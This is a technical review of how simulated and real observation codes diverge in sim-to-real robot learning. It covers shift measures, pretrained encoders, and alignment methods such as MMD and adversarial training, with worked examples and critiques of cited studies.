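Value estimates can be wrong even without a shift, because the codes for simulated and real observations are too close together. In the sliding block example, the penalty is 1 point for a catch and 10 for a fall. If the same reading has the same code on the rough simulated table and the smooth real one, a critic that minimises squared error learns the average value over its data. With 5% real data, the estimated value of leaving the block is −0.5, which is better than the −1 for a catch. The policy therefore leaves the block alone, and on the real table the block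 falls every time. With more than 10% real data, the policy always catches the block, even on the rough table, where this is unnecessary.

If real codes instead lie far from the training codes, the critic must extrapolate, and further learning can spread its errors. A critic typically learns from its own estimates. Its training target for an action is the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next situation, where the discount factor γ is the weight on later rewards. If an error adds 0.1 to every target, the final error E satisfies E = 0.1 + γE, which gives E = 10 for γ = 0.99. The policy makes this worse because it favours the actions with the highest estimates, which are more often too high than too low.

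### Plans that succeed only in the model

Some robots plan with a latent dynamics model, also called a latent world model. The planner tests action sequences in the model, and the robot carries out the one with the best predicted result.

For the robot with position x, a perfect model in simulation is z_next = z + a, and the best plan is a = −z, which reaches the target in one step. With the constant offset of 0.2, this plan takes the robot to −0.2. The model predicts a code of 0 and the new code is 0, so comparing them does not reveal the error. With the reversed code, the plan doubles the error at every step, so after ten steps the error is more than 1,000 times as large, compared with 58 times for the more cautious policy head. In this case the predicted and new codes differ, and a method can use such differences to correct the latent dynamics.

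Model errors build up more over longer plans. If each step multiplies the existing error by 1.5 and adds 0.01, the total after ten steps is about 1.13. Lin and Sun build on a method that limits this buildup by keeping imagined trajectories short, but they still found that their model predicted accurately only near its recent data. Outside this region, its error was larger than a random model's. A new domain can lead the robot outside this region.

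Searching for a good plan also selects for errors in the model. Suppose 1,000 plans are all worth 0, and the model's estimates of them have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will have an estimated value of about 3.2. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) describes a related mismatch that exists even without a change of domain. A world model learns to predict next states, but the planner uses it to find actions. With additional training data generated to narrow this gap, planning by following the model's derivatives matched or outperformed a standard search method on manipulation and navigation tasks in a tenth of the time. This remedy does not address the further error that a shifted starting code would add.

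### A bound on the loss from different dynamics

Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation by Capturing Representation Mismatch*, relate a difference between codes to a difference in performance. Their method is Policy Adaptation by Representation Mismatch (PAR). They assume that the two domains share states, actions and rewards and differ only in what happens next, that no reward exceeds r_max in size, and that each pair of state s and action a has its own unique code z. Write s′_src and s′_tar for the next states in the source and target domains, and J_src(π) and J_tar(π) for the expected returns of a policy π. Their theorem states that

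J_tar(π) − J_src(π) ≥ −C · E[√KL(P(z | s′_src) ‖ P(z | s′_tar))] − C · E[√|H(s′_src) − H(s′_tar)|],

with C = √2 · γ · r_max / (1 − γ)².

E averages over the states and actions the policy visits in the source domain. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The first term, the representation mismatch, compares what can be inferred about z from the next state in each domain. Lyu and colleagues treat the second term as a constant because both domains are fixed.

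The proof first writes the difference in return as a sum of one-step differences in the value of the next state. No value can exceed r_max / (1 − γ) in size, so the total variation distance between the next-state distributions bounds each difference. A standard inequality bounds this distance in terms of the square root of a KL divergence. Since every state and action has its own code, z can replace them. A final identity converts the divergence between next states into a divergence between codes, plus the entropy term.

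The identity does not hold in general. It equates a KL divergence, which is never negative, with the information that s′_tar gives about z minus the information that s′_src gives. This difference can be negative, for example if the simulator is free of noise and reality is not. The earlier steps still support a bound in terms of the dynamics, but not, in general, one in terms of the codes. The constant C is also very large. For γ = 0.99, it is about 14,000 · r_max, while two returns can differ by at most 200 · r_max, so the bound is informative only if the average square root in the first term is below about 0.014.

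In practice, PAR uses a simpler quantity. An encoder f turns states into codes, and a second network g predicts the next code from the present code and the action. Both learn from target data only. PAR then lowers the reward of each source transition according to how badly g predicts it:

r_new = r − β · ‖g(f(s), a) − f(s′)‖²,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the code for the sliding block is its position in centimetres. After a tenth of a second, g predicts 9.5 cm of travel, as on the smooth real table, but the simulated block travels 7.5 cm. With β = 0.5, leaving the block alone in simulation now costs 2 points. If catching it incurs no penalty of its own, the policy will catch the block even with only 5% real data.

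PAR uses its codes only to detect different dynamics and does not feed them to the policy or the critic. The theorem and the method therefore concern the dynamics gap and provide no evidence about a policy head that receives shifted codes.

Lyu and colleagues tested PAR on four simulated robots, with target versions that had restricted joints or altered body parts. They allowed 100,000 steps in the target domain. PAR performed best on 6 of 8 tasks when the source simulator was available for new trials, and on 17 of 24 when only recorded source data was available. It was less reliable with recordings that mixed behaviour from different stages of training, leading on only 4 of 8 tasks. Removing the penalty usually lowered final performance.

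A later retest of PAR was less favourable. *DADiff* (Chen, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single code with a series of increasingly noisy versions of the next state, taken from a diffusion model, which generates predictions by removing noise step by step. The paper derives a bound that sums the differences between the domains over the whole series and obtains PAR's bound as the special case with one code, although this derivation relies on the same doubtful identity. With noise added to the robots' actions, PAR lost 8–11% of its return on a hopping robot and 4–45% on a walking one, while DADiff lost less than 3% and 6–17% respectively. The averages cover only five training runs and vary widely, and PAR's loss on the walking robot did not grow steadily with the noise.

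Chen and colleagues attribute PAR's losses to its assumption of unique codes, but their experiment does not isolate this cause. The losses could also come from the penalty itself. With noisy actions, g can at best predict an average next code, so PAR penalises even source transitions that follow the target's dynamics exactly. Chen and colleagues also report that methods that modify rewards, including PAR, did poorly on a running robot without thighs. Lyu and colleagues had reported that PAR needed only half as much data as its best competitor on this task, so the advantage may depend on the implementation.

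*Bridging Dynamics Gaps via Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge for Cross-Domain Reinforcement Learning* (2026) questions the assumption that domains share rewards, because a change in dynamics can also make the rewards inconsistent. The sliding block is an example if the reward for leaving it alone includes the penalty for a fall.

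## How is the shift measured, and do pretrained encoders reduce it?

The most direct measure of latent shift is the average distance between the simulated and real codes of the same physical state. This requires matched pairs of observations, which are hard to collect, so many studies instead compare the overall distributions of simulated and real codes. Such comparisons can miss the most harmful errors. Encoders pretrained on large image collections help some policies transfer to a real robot, but results vary greatly between encoders, and success in simulation does not reliably predict which will work on the robot.

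### Measures with and without pairs

Suppose an engineer has n pairs of observations, each showing one physical state in both domains, with codes z_i in simulation and w_i in reality. The mean paired distance is

D_pair = (1/n) · Σ ‖z_i − w_i‖.

An engineer can obtain a pair of real and simulated observations by placing an object at a measured position and rendering the same scene in the simulator. Any error in the measurement adds to the distance between the pair's latent representations. That distance is purely an error only if both observations also share hidden factors such as friction.

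The simplest measure that doesn't require paired observations is the centroid distance, ‖μ_sim − μ_real‖, where μ_sim and μ_real are the average codes of the simulated and real observations. It detects an offset that affects all codes but ignores differences in the spread and shape of the two distributions.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two codes are:

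MMD² = mean k(z, z′) + mean k(w, w′) − 2 · mean k(z, w).

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero if codes from different domains are, on average, as similar to each other as codes from the same domain. With the kernel k(z, w) = z · w, MMD equals the distance between the two domains' centroids. With the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖z − w‖² / 2σ²), it also depends on spread and shape, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The result depends on the width σ. If σ is much larger than the spread of the codes, MMD again mostly measures the distance between centroids. If σ is much smaller than the usual distance between codes, hardly any two codes count as similar, and MMD reveals little about the shift.

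The Wasserstein distance matches each simulated code with a real one so that the average distance is as small as possible. For two sets of n codes,

W = minimum over matchings π of (1/n) · Σ ‖z_i − w_π(i)‖.

The true pairing is one of the possible matchings, so W cannot exceed D_pair. It also can't be smaller than the distance between the averages. Hence

‖μ_sim − μ_real‖ ≤ W ≤ D_pair.

A small centroid or Wasserstein distance therefore does not prove that the pairs are close, and a large one proves that they are far apart only if both sets cover the same physical states. If the cup stands on the left in most simulated scenes and on the right in most real ones, both distances can be large even with a perfect encoder.

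The Gromov-Wasserstein distance compares the distances inside one cloud with those inside the other:

GW² = minimum over π of (1/n²) · Σ ( ‖z_i − z_j‖ − ‖w_π(i) − w_π(j)‖ )², summed over all i and j.

The Gromov-Wasserstein distance between two sets of features is zero if one set is a rotated, reflected or translated copy of the other. This makes it useful for comparing separately trained encoders, whose coordinates are arbitrary, but a policy head trained on one set may still fail on the other even when the distance is zero. Lei and colleagues used Gromov-Wasserstein distance to compare the local geometry of simulated and real features, and Wasserstein distance to compare their overall position. They report that alignment tended to rise with task success.

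A domain classifier predicts from the code whether an observation is simulated or real. Guessing gives 50% accuracy if half of the test codes come from each domain, while always answering "simulation" gives 95% if 95% of them are simulated. The classifier can use cues that are too small to affect the distances, as well as differences between the recorded scenes, such as the position of the cup.

An accuracy near 50% may only mean that the classifier was too simple. Suppose the simulated codes lie evenly on a circle of radius 1 and the real ones on a concentric circle of radius 2. A linear classifier trained in the usual way stays near 50%, while a small network that can compute the radius classifies every code correctly. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) used linear classifiers to predict viewpoint,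 lighting and sensor noise from the codes that reach a policy's action network. The paper's training method moved accuracy closer to chance, but the paper notes that this does not show that all domain information is gone.

### Identical clouds, mismatched pairs

The measures without pairs can fail badly for the robot with position x from the earlier controller example. Suppose the robot visits the positions −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the simulated code is z = x. The table compares two real encoders, one that reverses the sign and one that adds 0.2. The MMD values use a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1.

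| Measure | Reversed code, −x | Offset code, x + 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean paired distance | 4 | 0.2 |
| Centroid distance | 0 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0 | 0.06 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 | 0.2 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein distance | 0 | 0 |
| Best possible domain classifier | 50% | 100% |

The reversed codes are the same four numbers as the simulated ones, so the two clouds have the same mean, spread and shape. The Wasserstein matching pairs the simulated 3 with the real 3, although the simulated 3 stands for position 3 and the real 3 for position −3. The reversed code drives the robot away from its target, while the offset leaves it only 0.2 short. An engineer who relied on the centroid distance, MMD, the Wasserstein distance or the classifier would wrongly choose the reversed encoder. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance would not distinguish the two encoders.

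### Dividing by the distance within one domain

The scale of the codes is arbitrary, so the engineer should divide the paired distance by the average distance between simulated codes of different states. In the example this average is 3.33, so the ratio is 1.2 for the reversed code and 0.06 for the offset. A ratio above 1 means real codes are typically farther from their simulated partners than simulated codes of different states are from each other.

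Whether a shift is large also depends on the length of the code. If each number in the code varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, two random codes are about √(2 · 64) ≈ 11 apart when they have 64 numbers and about 64 apart when they have 2,048. A shift of 11 is therefore about as large as the typical distance between two states in the shorter code, and about a sixth of that distance in the longer one.

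Sampling error separates the centroids of two small samples even when both come from the same domain. With 100 codes of 64 such numbers in each sample, the centroids lie about √(2 · 64 / 100) ≈ 1.1 apart. Splitting the simulated data in half and comparing the halves gives this baseline distance.

In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained policies to attack a simulated computer network, as a form of security testing, and moved them to other simulators. Between the first simulator and one of the targets, the centroid distance was 68.44 in the 60 original features and 28.05 in the 64-number codes of an encoder trained to align the two simulators. Saika and colleagues note that these distances are not directly comparable because they lie in different spaces. For example, if two states of one simulator were typically 70 apart in the original features and 7 apart in the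 codes, the shift relative to that spacing would have grown from about 1 to 4. The encoder's training also directly pulled the two centroids together, so a short distance between them is weak evidence that the codes mean the same thing in both simulators.

Later, though, the paper cites the drop in distance as part of the evidence that the encoder's codes do not depend on the simulator. The win rates on this target show no benefit from the encoder, since the policy won 47.4% of episodes without it and 45.2% with it. The gap in win rate between the two simulators shrank from 51.7 to 15.3 percentage points, but only because the win rate in the original simulator fell from 99.1% to 60.5%. A second target, which differed more from the original simulator, gives much better evidence of a benefit. There the policy won none of its episodes without the encoder and all 20 with it.

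In *One Phase Is Enough*, Marangola, Bronars and colleagues (2026) fitted a probability distribution to each policy's simulated codes and computed how likely the real codes were under it. They normalised this score properly, expressing it in standard deviations of the same score on held-out simulated runs. The real codes were more typical of the simulated ones for a policy trained directly by reinforcement learning than for one trained to imitate a teacher that could read the simulator's full state. The directly trained policy also succeeded more often in two of three real tasks and equally often in the third. However, the score does not show whether the shift caused the failures, because a failure can itself produce unusual codes. For example, a robot that has jammed a peg sees scenes that are rare in successful simulated runs.

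### Overlap in a plot

Many papers show the codes in a two-dimensional plot made with t-SNE or UMAP. Both methods arrange the codes on a plane so that close neighbours tend to stay close. t-SNE first converts distances into neighbour probabilities,

p(j | i) proportional to exp(−‖z_i − z_j‖² / 2σ_i²),

and chooses σ_i separately for each code so that all codes have about the same effective number of neighbours. It then looks for an arrangement on the plane with similar probabilities. Adjusting σ_i removes the local scale, so neither the size of a cluster nor the gap between two clusters can be read as a distance. UMAP also works from neighbours with a locally adjusted scale.

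The plot can mix the two domains even when one number in each code separates them perfectly. Suppose 64 numbers in each code vary with a standard deviation of 1 in both domains, and a 65th is 0 in simulation and 1 in reality. Two simulated codes are typically about 11.31 apart, and a simulated and a real one about 11.36. The domain hardly affects which codes are neighbours, so the plot mixes them, but a classifier can use the 65th number to identify the domain every time. This is one way to get the overlapping plots and almost perfect domain classification that Lei and colleagues observed. If the 65th number encodes friction, the policy head can use it even though the difference isn't visible in the plot.

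Simulated and real codes can also overlap when their pairs are mismatched, as the reversed code shows. Lines between paired codes would reveal the mismatch, but colouring the plot only by domain does not. *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (2025) presents a single, well-mixed cluster of simulated and real codes as evidence that its method aligns them. Saika and colleagues also call the overlap in their t-SNE plot the primary evidence of alignment. The first paper's success rates, which matched or exceeded those of the methods it compared, are better evidence than its plot.

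### Predicting the physical state from real codes

A stronger test is to train a small network to predict the physical state from the codes of simulated images, then apply it to the codes of real images. With the reversed code, the network would predict every position with the wrong sign. The test requires some real images with known states, but they don't need matching simulated images.

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) used this test in a large early study, *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (OOD, or out-of-distribution, means unlike the training data). They trained 240 autoencoders to compress simulated images of a robot finger and a cube into ten numbers each. They then froze the encoders and trained 11,520 policies on their outputs to reach the cube or push it to a goal. They tested the policies with cube colours that only the encoder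 had seen in training, colours new to both the encoder and the policy, a sphere in place of the cube, and a real robot.

An encoder's performance on familiar images predicted a policy's reward when the encoder knew the colours, but not reliably when the colours were new to it. The small prediction network's accuracy on unfamiliar images, including real ones, did predict performance under such shifts. Most of this relation came from the cube's position and rotation, which the reaching policies could learn only from the image. The test also needs little computation, since training a reaching policy took about 1,000 times as much as training the small network.

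Träuble and colleagues also tested disentanglement, the property that each number in the code represents a single factor, such as one joint angle. Disentanglement was weakly related to performance with held-out colours, but the relation disappeared when they compared encoders with similar prediction accuracy. Adding noise to the images during encoder training helped both in simulation and on the real robot.

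On the real robot, 960 reaching policies were run with a red cube. Policies whose encoders allowed accurate predictions from real images tended to perform better. Fifty policies with high scores on this test were then tried with green and blue cubes, and about 80% brought the finger within 5 cm of the cube. That figure covers only the selected policies, and reaching depends little on accurate simulated physics. For pushing, the paper reports successful examples on the real robot but no comparable success rate.

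### Comparing 23 pretrained encoders

Engineers now often use encoders pretrained on much larger collections of photographs or videos. This training may make the encoders less sensitive to the difference between rendered and real images. It cannot close a dynamics gap, because a single image of the sliding block does not show how smooth the table is.

*Bridging the Sim2Real Gap* (Yardi, Biruduganti and Ankile, 2025) compared 23 such encoders on more than 50,000 simulated and real images of a robot arm assembling a small table. They included convolutional networks, which build features from small patches of the image, and transformers, which relate patches across the whole image. The encoders trained on general images include CLIP (images with captions), DINOv2 (images without labels) and several networks trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Others, such as R3M and MCR, were trained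 on recordings of people or robots handling objects.

To test for task information, Yardi and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a linear function to predict the robot's action from the code. The Action Score is

AS = max(0, 1 − mean squared error on held-out images).

To compare the domains, they standardised the codes, reduced them all to the same number of dimensions d\*, and rescaled each dimension to run from 0 to 1 over both domains together. The Domain Invariance Score is

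DIS = max(0, 1 − ‖μ_real − μ_sim‖ / √d\*).

Encoders pretrained on manipulation had consistently higher Action Scores, and R3M beat networks of the same design trained on ImageNet. Larger encoders were not consistently better. Yardi and colleagues rank MCR, a convolutional network trained on robot manipulation, best overall and DINOv2 worst.

The paper also concludes that convolutional networks are less sensitive to the domain than transformers, but this result is doubtful because the paper is inconsistent about whether a higher or lower DIS is better. By the formula, a higher DIS means closer centroids. Elsewhere, the paper calls a lower DIS better and describes the best encoders as lying on the left of a plot with DIS on the horizontal axis.

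The score also has the weaknesses of any centroid distance, and dividing by √d\* adds another. If one of 64 dimensions were 0 for every simulated image and 1 for every real one, the domains would be perfectly separable, but DIS could still be 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. Because the rescaling uses the full range instead of the typical distance within a domain, a single extreme image can raise the score. Yardi and colleagues ran no robot trials and do not report how well a linear function fitted to simulated images predicts actions from real ones.

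### Newer tests with policies

The Action Score assumes that an encoder is good for control if it allows accurate predictions of actions. Dong, Tokmakov and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on this in *Capturing Visual Environment Structure Correlates with Control Performance*. They trained policies on nine encoders in four simulated test settings and checked which easier-to-compute measures predicted success. The policies' error in predicting demonstrated actions was a poor predictor, with an average correlation of −0.29. A score for how well simple linear layers could recover the physical state, such as object positions and joint angles, had an average correlation of 0.75. But with only nine encoders, a correlation of 0.75 in a single setting would be consistent with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9.

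No encoder was best in every setting. Networks trained on ImageNet did well in a simulator with cartoonish images, DINO encoders in detailed kitchens, and R3M in scenes built to resemble real robot setups. Dong and colleagues also tested five encoders on a physical arm and found that state prediction in simulation again correlated with success. However, they collected 100 real demonstrations per task for these policies, so the result bears on choosing an encoder but doesn't test whether a policy transfers from simulation to reality.

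Marangola and colleagues trained policies in simulation, using seven frozen encoders, to insert a peg into a hole with 2 mm of clearance. They then ran the three best policies on a real arm for 30 trials each.

| Encoder | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small transformer | 82.2% | 66.7% |
| DINOv3, convolutional network | 73.4% | 3.3% |
| SigLIP 2, transformer trained on images with text | 73.2% | 10.0% |

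The two DINOv3 encoders share a pretraining method, but the transformer succeeded 20 times and the convolutional network once. In contrast, Yardi and colleagues reported an advantage for convolutional networks. The DINOv3 result comes from a single task, though, and the transformer's figure is from the best of three training runs. Marangola and colleagues did not measure the distance between simulated and real codes for each encoder, so the trials don't show whether the better encoder had a smaller shift.

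In the policies that imitate a teacher, letting training on simulated images change the encoder, instead of freezing it, lowered real-world success from 23.3% to 6.7% on peg insertion and from 30.0% to 16.7% on pushing a T-shaped block. Success in simulation fell by less than four percentage points. The training may have adapted the encoder to rendered images, but the real-world drops amount to only five and four trials out of 30.

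How each study represented images may help explain why DINOv2 came last for Yardi and colleagues while its successor did best for Marangola and colleagues. Yardi and colleagues used one vector per image. Marangola and colleagues kept a separate vector for each patch and let the policy learn how to combine them, because a single summary vector was not enough for precise manipulation. *Patch Policy* (2026) provides further evidence from transfer in the opposite direction. Policies trained on real data and run in simulation did better on all three tasks with patch vectors than with one vector for the whole image.

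## Does matching the overall distributions of codes restore the policy?

Matching the overall distributions of simulated and real codes, called marginal alignment, can restore much of a policy's performance when the two domains differ only in appearance. In one test on a physical arm, it raised success at a reaching task from 15% to about 90%. The method is attractive because it needs only a collection of real observations, with no rewards, demonstrations or matched pairs from the real robot. But even a perfect match does not prove that each real code represents the right situation, and the matching can itself cause errors if the domains differ in physics or contain different situations.

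### Training an encoder to match two sets of codes

The most direct method adds a distance between the two distributions to the training loss. At each step, the engineer encodes a batch of simulated and a batch of real observations and adjusts the encoder to lower

L = L_task + β · MMD²,

where L_task is the usual loss on simulated data, β is a weight, and MMD is the maximum mean discrepancy. Lowering MMD² pulls simulated and real codes together and pushes codes from the same domain apart, and the two effects cancel when the distributions match. Long, Cao and colleagues (2015) used a loss of this kind to classify images in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*.

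With a Gaussian kernel of width σ, two codes σ apart attract each other more than 30,000 times as strongly as two codes 5σ apart. If the real codes start far from the simulated ones, the loss is therefore large but barely changes the encoder. A wider kernel strengthens the attraction between distant codes but mostly compares averages.

A simpler loss, which Sun and Saenko introduced for neural networks in *Deep CORAL* (2016), compares only the covariance matrices of the codes:

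L_cov = ‖C_sim − C_real‖².

Each matrix records how much every number in the code varies and which numbers vary together. It doesn't include the averages, so adding 0.2 to every real code leaves this loss at zero.

Adversarial training replaces the fixed formula with a second network, a domain classifier, which estimates the probability q that a code comes from simulation. For simulated codes z and real codes w, the classifier learns to lower

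L_dom = −mean log q(z) − mean log(1 − q(w)),

while the encoder learns to raise it. Ganin and Lempitsky (2015), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, trained both networks in a single pass by placing a gradient reversal layer between them. In the forward direction, this layer leaves the code unchanged. In the backward direction, it multiplies the gradient by a negative number, so a correction that would help the classifier recognise the domain becomes one that hinders it. If the classifier can do no better than guess, q is 0.5 for every code and L_dom is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39.

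When one encoder serves both domains, matching also changes the simulated codes, and the policy head has to adapt to them. Tzeng and colleagues (2017) avoided this in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*. They trained an encoder and a classifier on labelled source data and froze both. They then trained a copy of the encoder on target data to produce codes that a domain classifier could not distinguish from the source codes. For a robot, this leaves the policy's behaviour in simulation unchanged.

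Freezing the source encoder also rules out the useless solution of giving every observation the same code. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that such an encoder makes any distance between the domains zero. When the source encoder is frozen and its codes vary, a target encoder that produces only one code cannot match their distribution.

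### A robot arm that adapts without rewards

Yoneda, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Through Latent Alignment*, applied this method to robot policies. They froze the policy head, stored a collection of simulated codes, and adapted the encoder to the new environment with an adversarial loss based on the Wasserstein distance. They also added a dynamics loss, for which they trained two small networks on simulated codes, one to predict the next code from the current code and action, and the other to infer the action from two successive codes. This loss adapts the encoder so that the networks' predictions also hold in the new environment.

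They tested the policy on a physical UR-5 arm. It had learned in simulation to move the gripper to a red disc on a table, using a single camera image as its only input. Without adaptation, the arm kept moving to the edge of the table wherever the disc lay and succeeded in 15% of 20 trials. After the encoder adapted to images from random movements of the real arm, about 90% of trials succeeded. The task suits the method well because each action is a small displacement of the gripper, so friction and mass probably matter little, and because random movements are likely to visit similar positions in both domains.

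Yoneda and colleagues also changed the appearance of nine simulated control tasks and removed parts of the method in turn. The table gives the average return over all nine tasks.

| Change | No adaptation | Full method | Without dynamics loss | Without adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 228 | 602 | 615 | 176 |
| Colours | 234 | 536 | 534 | 117 |
| Camera position | 345 | 417 | 407 | 208 |

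The adversarial loss accounts for nearly all of the improvement. With the dynamics loss alone, the policies did worse than with no adaptation. Yoneda and colleagues suspect that, without the adversarial loss, the prediction networks receive codes unlike those they were trained on and so give the encoder misleading corrections.

In another comparison, adaptation recovered only about a third of the lost performance. The original policies' average return was 835 in the unchanged environment and 213 with a new background, and adaptation raised the latter to 425. Performance also did not rise steadily with further adaptation, so a team without rewards cannot easily tell when to stop.

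### Drones that fly by stereo depth

*Depth Transfer* (Yu, De Wagter and de Croon, 2025) used adversarial alignment to fly a drone between obstacles. A simulator supplies exact depth images, whereas a stereo camera estimates depth by comparing two pictures and makes errors on reflections and surfaces without texture. Yu and colleagues trained an encoder to compress exact depth images into codes of 64 numbers, and a policy to fly using those codes. They then retrained only the encoder on stereo images, using gradient reversal and a reconstruction loss, which requires a decoder to recover the image from its code.

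This step used about 80,000 exact and 80,000 stereo images from the training simulator and 6,000 images from a real camera. The images did not need to be paired. The preprint of *Depth Transfer* (2025) reports the following success rates, each from 80 flights in the training simulator.

| Depth images and training | Success |
|---|---|
| Exact depth, original encoder | 92.5% |
| Stereo depth, original encoder | 40.0% |
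| Stereo depth, encoder retrained by reconstruction only | 63.8% |
| Stereo depth, encoder retrained with alignment | 77.5% |
| Stereo depth, alignment plus a memory of past images | 81.2% |
| Stereo depth, policy trained on stereo from the start | 78.8% |

With alignment, the policy performed about as well as one trained on stereo images from the start, which took 50 hours to train instead of 18. However, nearly two thirds of the gain in success rate, from 40.0% to 77.5%, came from retraining by reconstruction alone. The alignment loss added 11 successful flights out of 80, a difference that chance would produce in about one in twenty such comparisons. The 77.5% is also the best result from several alignment strengths, so it may be slightly too high.

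These flights test only the appearance gap, since both kinds of depth image come from the same simulator. A real drone flying outdoors with the original encoder moved erratically sideways and had two collisions, but it reached its target with the aligned encoder. Yu and colleagues report that alignment also increased success and speed and reduced collisions over a series of forest flights. Most of the remaining failures involved very thin branches or drift in the drone's estimate of its own position. Yu and colleagues had separately tuned the simulated trajectories to resemble the real drone's response, so alignment did not have to compensate for the whole dynamics gap.

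It is hard to tell how closely the real and simulated codes matched. Yu and colleagues measured a separability index, the share of codes whose nearest neighbour comes from the same domain, and alignment lowered it from 0.97 to 0.86. If the index used equal numbers of codes from each domain, complete mixing would give about 0.5, so 0.86 would indicate that the domains were still largely separate. If it used 80,000 simulated and 6,000 real codes, complete mixing would give about 0.87, so the match would be nearly perfect by this measure.

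*Flying in Clutter on Monocular RGB by Learning in 3D Radiance Fields* (2025) extends the approach to ordinary colour images. It aligns the codes of a drone's camera images with those of simulated images rendered from three-dimensional reconstructions of scenes, and it reports safe, agile flight in simulation and reality. The reported result is for the whole system, which also includes a faster renderer, so it provides little evidence of how much alignment contributed.

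### A bound on the error in the target domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a reason to expect that matching helps. Their result applies to a classifier with two possible answers, such as a policy head that either catches the sliding block or leaves it alone. Write ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) for the share of wrong answers that a head h gives in the source and target domains. Then

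ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ.

The domain distance d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of heads, between how often the two heads disagree in the source and how often they disagree in the target. The joint error λ is the smallest value of ε_S(h\*) + ε_T(h\*) that any single head h\* can achieve.

The bound follows from comparing h with the best joint head h\*. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½d higher in the target than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*) of the time. Adding these limits gives the bound.

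An engineer can estimate a domain distance from unlabelled codes by training a domain classifier. If the best classifier is correct for a share A of the codes, with equal numbers from each domain, the estimate is d = 4A − 2. It is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. Adversarial training lowers this part of the bound by making the classifier's task harder. (Strictly, the classifier must be able to represent every disagreement between two heads.)

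The bound is too loose to guarantee success in practice. Lei and colleagues could identify the domain from their policies' codes almost every time, so ½d would be about 1 and the bound would permit any error rate. Estimating d from m codes per domain also adds the term

4 · √((2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m),

where v measures the complexity of the heads and δ is the probability that the bound fails. For a linear head on 64-number codes, v is 65. With 80,000 codes per domain and δ = 0.05, this term alone is about 0.56. The theory also takes the distribution of situations as given, whereas a robot's actions determine which situations it meets next.

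### Why a smaller distance can mean a larger joint error

Changing the encoder changes λ as well as d, because even the best head can use only what the code contains. In the sliding block example, the block is moving at 1 m/s, 0.3 m from the edge, with μ = 0.5 in simulation and 0.1 in reality. If the code includes friction, a domain classifier is always right, so ½d = 1. A head that catches the block only when friction is low is also always right, so λ = 0. If alignment removes friction from the code, ½d falls to 0, but every head is wrong in one of the two worlds, so λ = 1.

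For a head that is perfect in simulation, the bound is 1 in both cases. Yet a single head can succeed in both simulation and reality only if the code includes friction. The engineer cannot detect this loss from unlabelled data, because measuring λ requires the right actions for real observations.

Zhao and colleagues give an example in which alignment fails even though a head could classify the original observations perfectly. The source observations are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is "yes" above −0.5. The target observations are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is "yes" below 1.5. A head that outputs "yes" between −0.5 and 1.5 makes no errors in either domain.

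Now suppose the encoder adds 1 to every source observation and subtracts 1 from every target observation. Both sets of codes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so any distance between their distributions is zero. But the right answer is "yes" for codes above 0.5 in the source and for codes below 0.5 in the target. For any code, a head's answer is wrong in exactly one domain, so its two error rates add up to 1, and a head with no errors in the source is wrong about every target observation.

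An encoder that mapped each target observation x to 2 − x instead would have solved the problem. The target codes would still be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the right answer would be "yes" above 0.5 in both domains. The alignment loss and the source error are the same for both encoders, so minimizing them does not favor the one that works.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the joint error that applies when the right answers occur with different frequencies in the two domains. Their proof uses information theory, but a simple argument gives the main idea. Suppose a robot must reach left in a share p_S of simulated scenes and p_T of real ones. If the codes have identical distributions, any head reaches left equally often in both domains, say in a share q of scenes. It must then be wrong in at least |q − p_S| of the simulated scenes and |q − p_T| of the real ones. Hence

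ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) ≥ |p_S − p_T|.

Suppose the cup stands on the left in 80% of simulated scenes and 20% of real ones. If the two distributions of codes match, the policy's error rates in simulation and reality add up to at least 0.6, so a policy that is perfect in simulation must fail in at least 60% of real scenes. An encoder that output the cup's position would avoid these errors, but the two distributions would then visibly differ.

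*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from the lower bound that better alignment means a worse joint error. This is slightly too strong, because the bound limits the best possible result, and the actual error need not rise every time the match improves. Zhao and colleagues recommend aligning the frequencies of the right answers as well. An engineer can do this in a simulator by placing the cup on the left in only 20% of scenes, but must first know or estimate how often it is on the left in real scenes.

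### Alignment that makes the controller worse

The reversed controller from earlier, with the code z = −x and the action a = −0.5z, shows the same problem in a policy that acts repeatedly. If the robot's positions are symmetric around 0, the reversal does not change any marginal alignment loss, so training would leave it in place.

Alignment can even produce such a failure from a milder one. Suppose the real encoder returns z = cx and training can adjust only c. If the positions have a variance of 5, the covariance loss is

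L_cov = (5c² − 5)² = 25(c² − 1)²,

which is zero at c = 1 and at c = −1. From a start at c = 0.2, training raises c to 1. The robot's error, which had shrunk by 10% per step, now shrinks by 50%. From a start at c = −0.2, training lowers c to −1, and the error, which had grown by 10% per step, now grows by 50%. The alignment loss falls from about 23 to 0 in both cases.
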